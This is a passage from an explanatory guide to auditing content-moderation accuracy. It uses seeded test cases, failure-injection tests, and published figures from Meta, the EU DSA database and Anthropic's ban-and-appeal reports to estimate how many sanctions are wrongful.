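A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the platform puts into the ordinary review queue. Pinhole builds its innocent cases from old flags that three experienced people independently judged wrong. It copies these cases to dummy accounts and shows them on the usual screen. If a reviewer approves a suspension, Pinhole records the mistake and suspends nobody.

Reviewers who make no wrong approvals in 300 innocent cases may still make some in other cases. If they wrongly approved 1% of such cases, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no mistakes and the sample isn't tiny, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit.

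The gun service described earlier produces 1,000 false flags a day, which shows what these limits mean in practice:

| Innocent cases, no wrong approvals | Highest plausible error rate | Wrongful bans a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

At three minutes each, 300 cases take 15 hours to review and 3,000 take 150 hours. Pinhole could add 20 cases a day, which would take an hour to review, and have its first 300 results in 15 days. If reviewers got 15 of the 300 wrong, the best estimate of their error rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%.

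A good overall score can hide high error rates for individual reviewers or categories. If ten reviewers split 300 cases, each handles only 30, so a reviewer with a perfect score could still be wrong nearly 10% of the time. If only ten of the cases are in Tamil, the error rate on Tamil cases could be as high as 26% even after a perfect score. Pinhole should test its riskiest categories separately instead of relying on the overall score.

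The cases also have to be as hard as real ones. Reviewers who correctly clear 300 hairdryers may still ban people who sell replica guns. Pinhole also needs some guilty cases, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by clearing everything. It tells staff that the tests exist but not which cases they are. Some will guess, since a dummy account with no friends or history looks odd, and they may review it more carefully than a real member's case.

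### What a 99% confirmation rate means

If Pinhole's reviewers confirm 99% of the classifier's flags, the flags may be excellent or the reviewers may be deferring to the software. A small seeded test can show which. If Pinhole added 30 wrongly flagged cases to the review queue, careful reviewers would confirm hardly any of them, while reviewers who confirm 90% of wrong flags would confirm about 27. A sample this small is enough to discover that reviewers are approving almost everything, though Pinhole would need a large one to prove that mistakes are very rare.

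With both kinds of seeded case, Pinhole can also estimate how many real sanctions are wrong. Suppose that reviewers confirm 98% of guilty test cases and 20% of innocent ones, and that they confirm 900 of 1,000 real flags. If w is the number of wrong flags, then:

0.98 × (1,000 − w) + 0.20 × w = 900

This gives w ≈ 103. Reviewers would have confirmed about 20% of those, so about 21 of the 900 sanctions, or 2.3%, are probably wrong. The estimate depends on the test cases being about as difficult as the real ones. If the real innocent cases are harder, the true number is higher.

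### Causing failures on purpose

Pinhole causes failures on purpose, because records from a normal month can't show what the software would do in an abnormal one. It uses dummy accounts so that no member suffers if the design is wrong.

The test imitates an absence of reviewers by sending flags to a queue that nobody can open. After 48 hours, every hold should have ended and every account holder should still be able to sign in. The tester should leave the queue closed for at least a week, because some other timer may close a case after five days. She should also file appeals against several seven-day suspensions. Those members should get back in after three days with their appeals still unread, unless a reviewer recorded a safety risk before the test.

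The tester sends 20,000 flags in an hour to fill the queue. She then counts the cases, because some software drops messages when it runs out of room. If Pinhole loses a case but keeps the hold, the member waits for a review that will never happen, and if it loses a report of a threat, nobody will read the report.

A restart can expose timers kept only in temporary memory. The tester places a ten-minute hold on an account, restarts the account service five minutes later, and tries to upload a photograph eleven minutes after placing the hold. If the service has lost the end time, the upload will still fail. She should also restart the service just after it suspends an account but before it marks the approval as used. When the request arrives again, the member should still have only one seven-day suspension.

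The last test checks whether a successful appeal stops a sanction already in progress. The tester suspends a dummy account with 4,000 photographs, which the software hides one by one, and an appeal reviewer clears the case before the software finishes. Unless the programmers planned for this, the software may let the member log in again but continue hiding her photographs. The test should end with every photograph visible, no strike on the account, and a correction to any notice already sent.

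A related test reveals a gap in Pinhole's table of permitted changes. A reviewer who notices her mistake a minute after approving a suspension cannot directly cancel it before the account service acts, because the table doesn't permit a change from "approved" to "cleared". Pinhole should add that change to the table.

After every software update, a tester should also upload a harmless picture that the matcher is known to flag, check that the dummy account can still log in, have a reviewer clear the picture, and then upload something else. This takes a few minutes and would have tested both parts of the Discord bug.

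### Meta's precision figures

People outside a company usually can't run these tests, so they depend on published figures. Meta has started to publish one of the more useful figures, enforcement precision, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defined as the share of its removals that were correct. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

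Unlike an appeal rate, this figure is meant to cover removals that nobody challenged. But it concerns posts, so it doesn't show how many account bans were wrong. It also averages across very different rules, and Meta itself judges whether its decisions were correct.

Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This rate is much lower than one removal in ten only because it is a share of all posts, including those Meta left alone. Meta counted hundreds of billions of posts, and 0.1% of even 200 billion would be 200 million.

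A long-term average can also hide a brief surge in mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025, while the rate of mistakes otherwise stayed consistent. If a bug doubles a platform's mistakes for three days, the total for the quarter rises by only about 3%. An auditor should therefore ask for daily figures.

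### The EU's database

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms send copies of their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Its front page recently showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in 180 days, with 43% of decisions fully automated.

A person didn't necessarily make the other 57%. The platforms label their own decisions, and their labels don't always agree with what they publish elsewhere. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with eight platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it supposedly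 made them on the day users posted the content.

Even the totals that platforms report differ from those they send to the database. For action taken on their own initiative under their own rules, LinkedIn reported about 4 million cases but sent the database only 150,000, and YouTube reported 30 million, excluding advertisements, but sent 170,000. Each platform's two figures should describe the same decisions, so an auditor should ask for an explanation of the gap before using either.

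The same reports show why "99% accurate" can mean very little. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for its automated moderation of users' content. Recall is the share of violations a system catches, so on these figures YouTube's system would miss 9,985 of every 10,000 violations. It could still be 98.9% accurate because nearly everything people upload is allowed. The recall figure is so low that it may reflect an unusual method or a reporting error.

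Account bans are particularly hard to study in the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that the database had no dedicated field for whether an action targeted an account or a post. Platforms had to choose "other" and explain in free text. According to Trujillo and colleagues, more than 75% of Meta's statements in late 2025 had the content type "other", and Meta labelled all of these as accounts.

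The database also omits users' options for appeal, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as relevant only to the person affected. A researcher can use the database to count bans but can't check whether Pinhole told a banned member how to challenge the ban.

### What reversal rates show

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This is good evidence that appeals help many people, but the 30% reversal rate isn't the error rate for all decisions, as was also the case with YouTube's appeals in 2020.

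Reversal rates also vary greatly between companies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that tabulates the official reports for the second half of 2025, gives 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the shopping site SHEIN. The reversal rate is a weaker measure of error than Maynard suggests in calling it the closest thing available to a self-graded error rate. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good, that appeal reviewers uphold whatever decision they see, or that many appeals were hopeless. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for making manifestly unfounded complaints in those six months, so hopeless appeals may partly explain its low rate.

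A platform that makes more mistakes can have a lower reversal rate on appeal. Suppose one platform wrongly bans 1,000 people and has a simple appeal form. Half of them appeal, along with 4,500 people who did break the rules. Careful reviewers reverse the 500 wrongful bans, which are 10% of the appealed decisions. Another platform wrongly bans only 100 people but hides its form. Twenty of them find it and appeal, as do 20 rule-breakers, and equally careful reviewers reverse 50% of the decisions.

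Outside bodies also hear disputes under the Act, and platforms seem to do badly there. The European Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Maynard counts 7,770 decisions across the very large platforms, 85.5% of them against the platform. But Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it decides for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the content, and that the number of these default decisions is large. They show that the platform failed to cooperate, but they don't show that its original decision was wrong.

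Dividing restored posts by appeals would give a meaningless success rate, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes posts that the company restored after finding a problem itself, and because users can't appeal some decisions involving extreme safety concerns, as the report notes.

### A worked example with few appeals

According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 3.5% of banned users appealed, assuming none appealed more than once, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded.

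The 42,000 successful appeals amount to only 0.4% of the bans, but the number of wrongful bans depends on how likely a wrongly banned user is to appeal:

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the same as everyone else | 1.2 million | 10.5% |

The table assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake and that the appeal reviewers missed none. Innocent people probably appeal more often than others, which makes the last row unlikely. But many innocent people may have lost an account they hardly used and opened another instead of appealing.

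The appeals process and the reasons for bans also complicate the figures. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so anyone who has lost the password can't use it. The published total also combines bans for misuse with bans on accounts opened in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and the two kinds may have very different error rates.

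Comparing two periods is also inconclusive. In the January 2026 edition of the same page, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. Bans rose almost eightfold in the next six months, while the share of banned users who appealed barely changed. The success rate of appeals rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. The company may have made more mistakes, become better at correcting them, or banned a different mix of users.

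Rechecking a random sample of bans would answer the question much better. Suppose new reviewers recheck 1,000 of the banned accounts, whether or not the owners appealed, and find 30 mistakes. The error rate is then probably between 2% and 4%, or roughly 230,000 to 460,000 wrongful bans. At three minutes a case, the check would take 50 hours.

### What an outside auditor should request

- The exact promise to be tested, with the version of the rules, the dates and any exceptions, agreed before she sees the results.
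- The sign-in system's list of blocked accounts, exported by a team that doesn't run moderation, and the approval log for the same dates.
- Daily results of the five searches, with an explanation of every case they found.
- Seeded-case results by rule, language and reviewer, together with the cases themselves.
- The latest failure tests, including those that failed, and the software version they used.
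- A random sample of disabled accounts that she chooses herself, including people who never appealed.
- Daily counts of bans, appeals and reversals, separated by the reason for the ban.
- A history of changes to thresholds, reviewers' targets and staff permissions.
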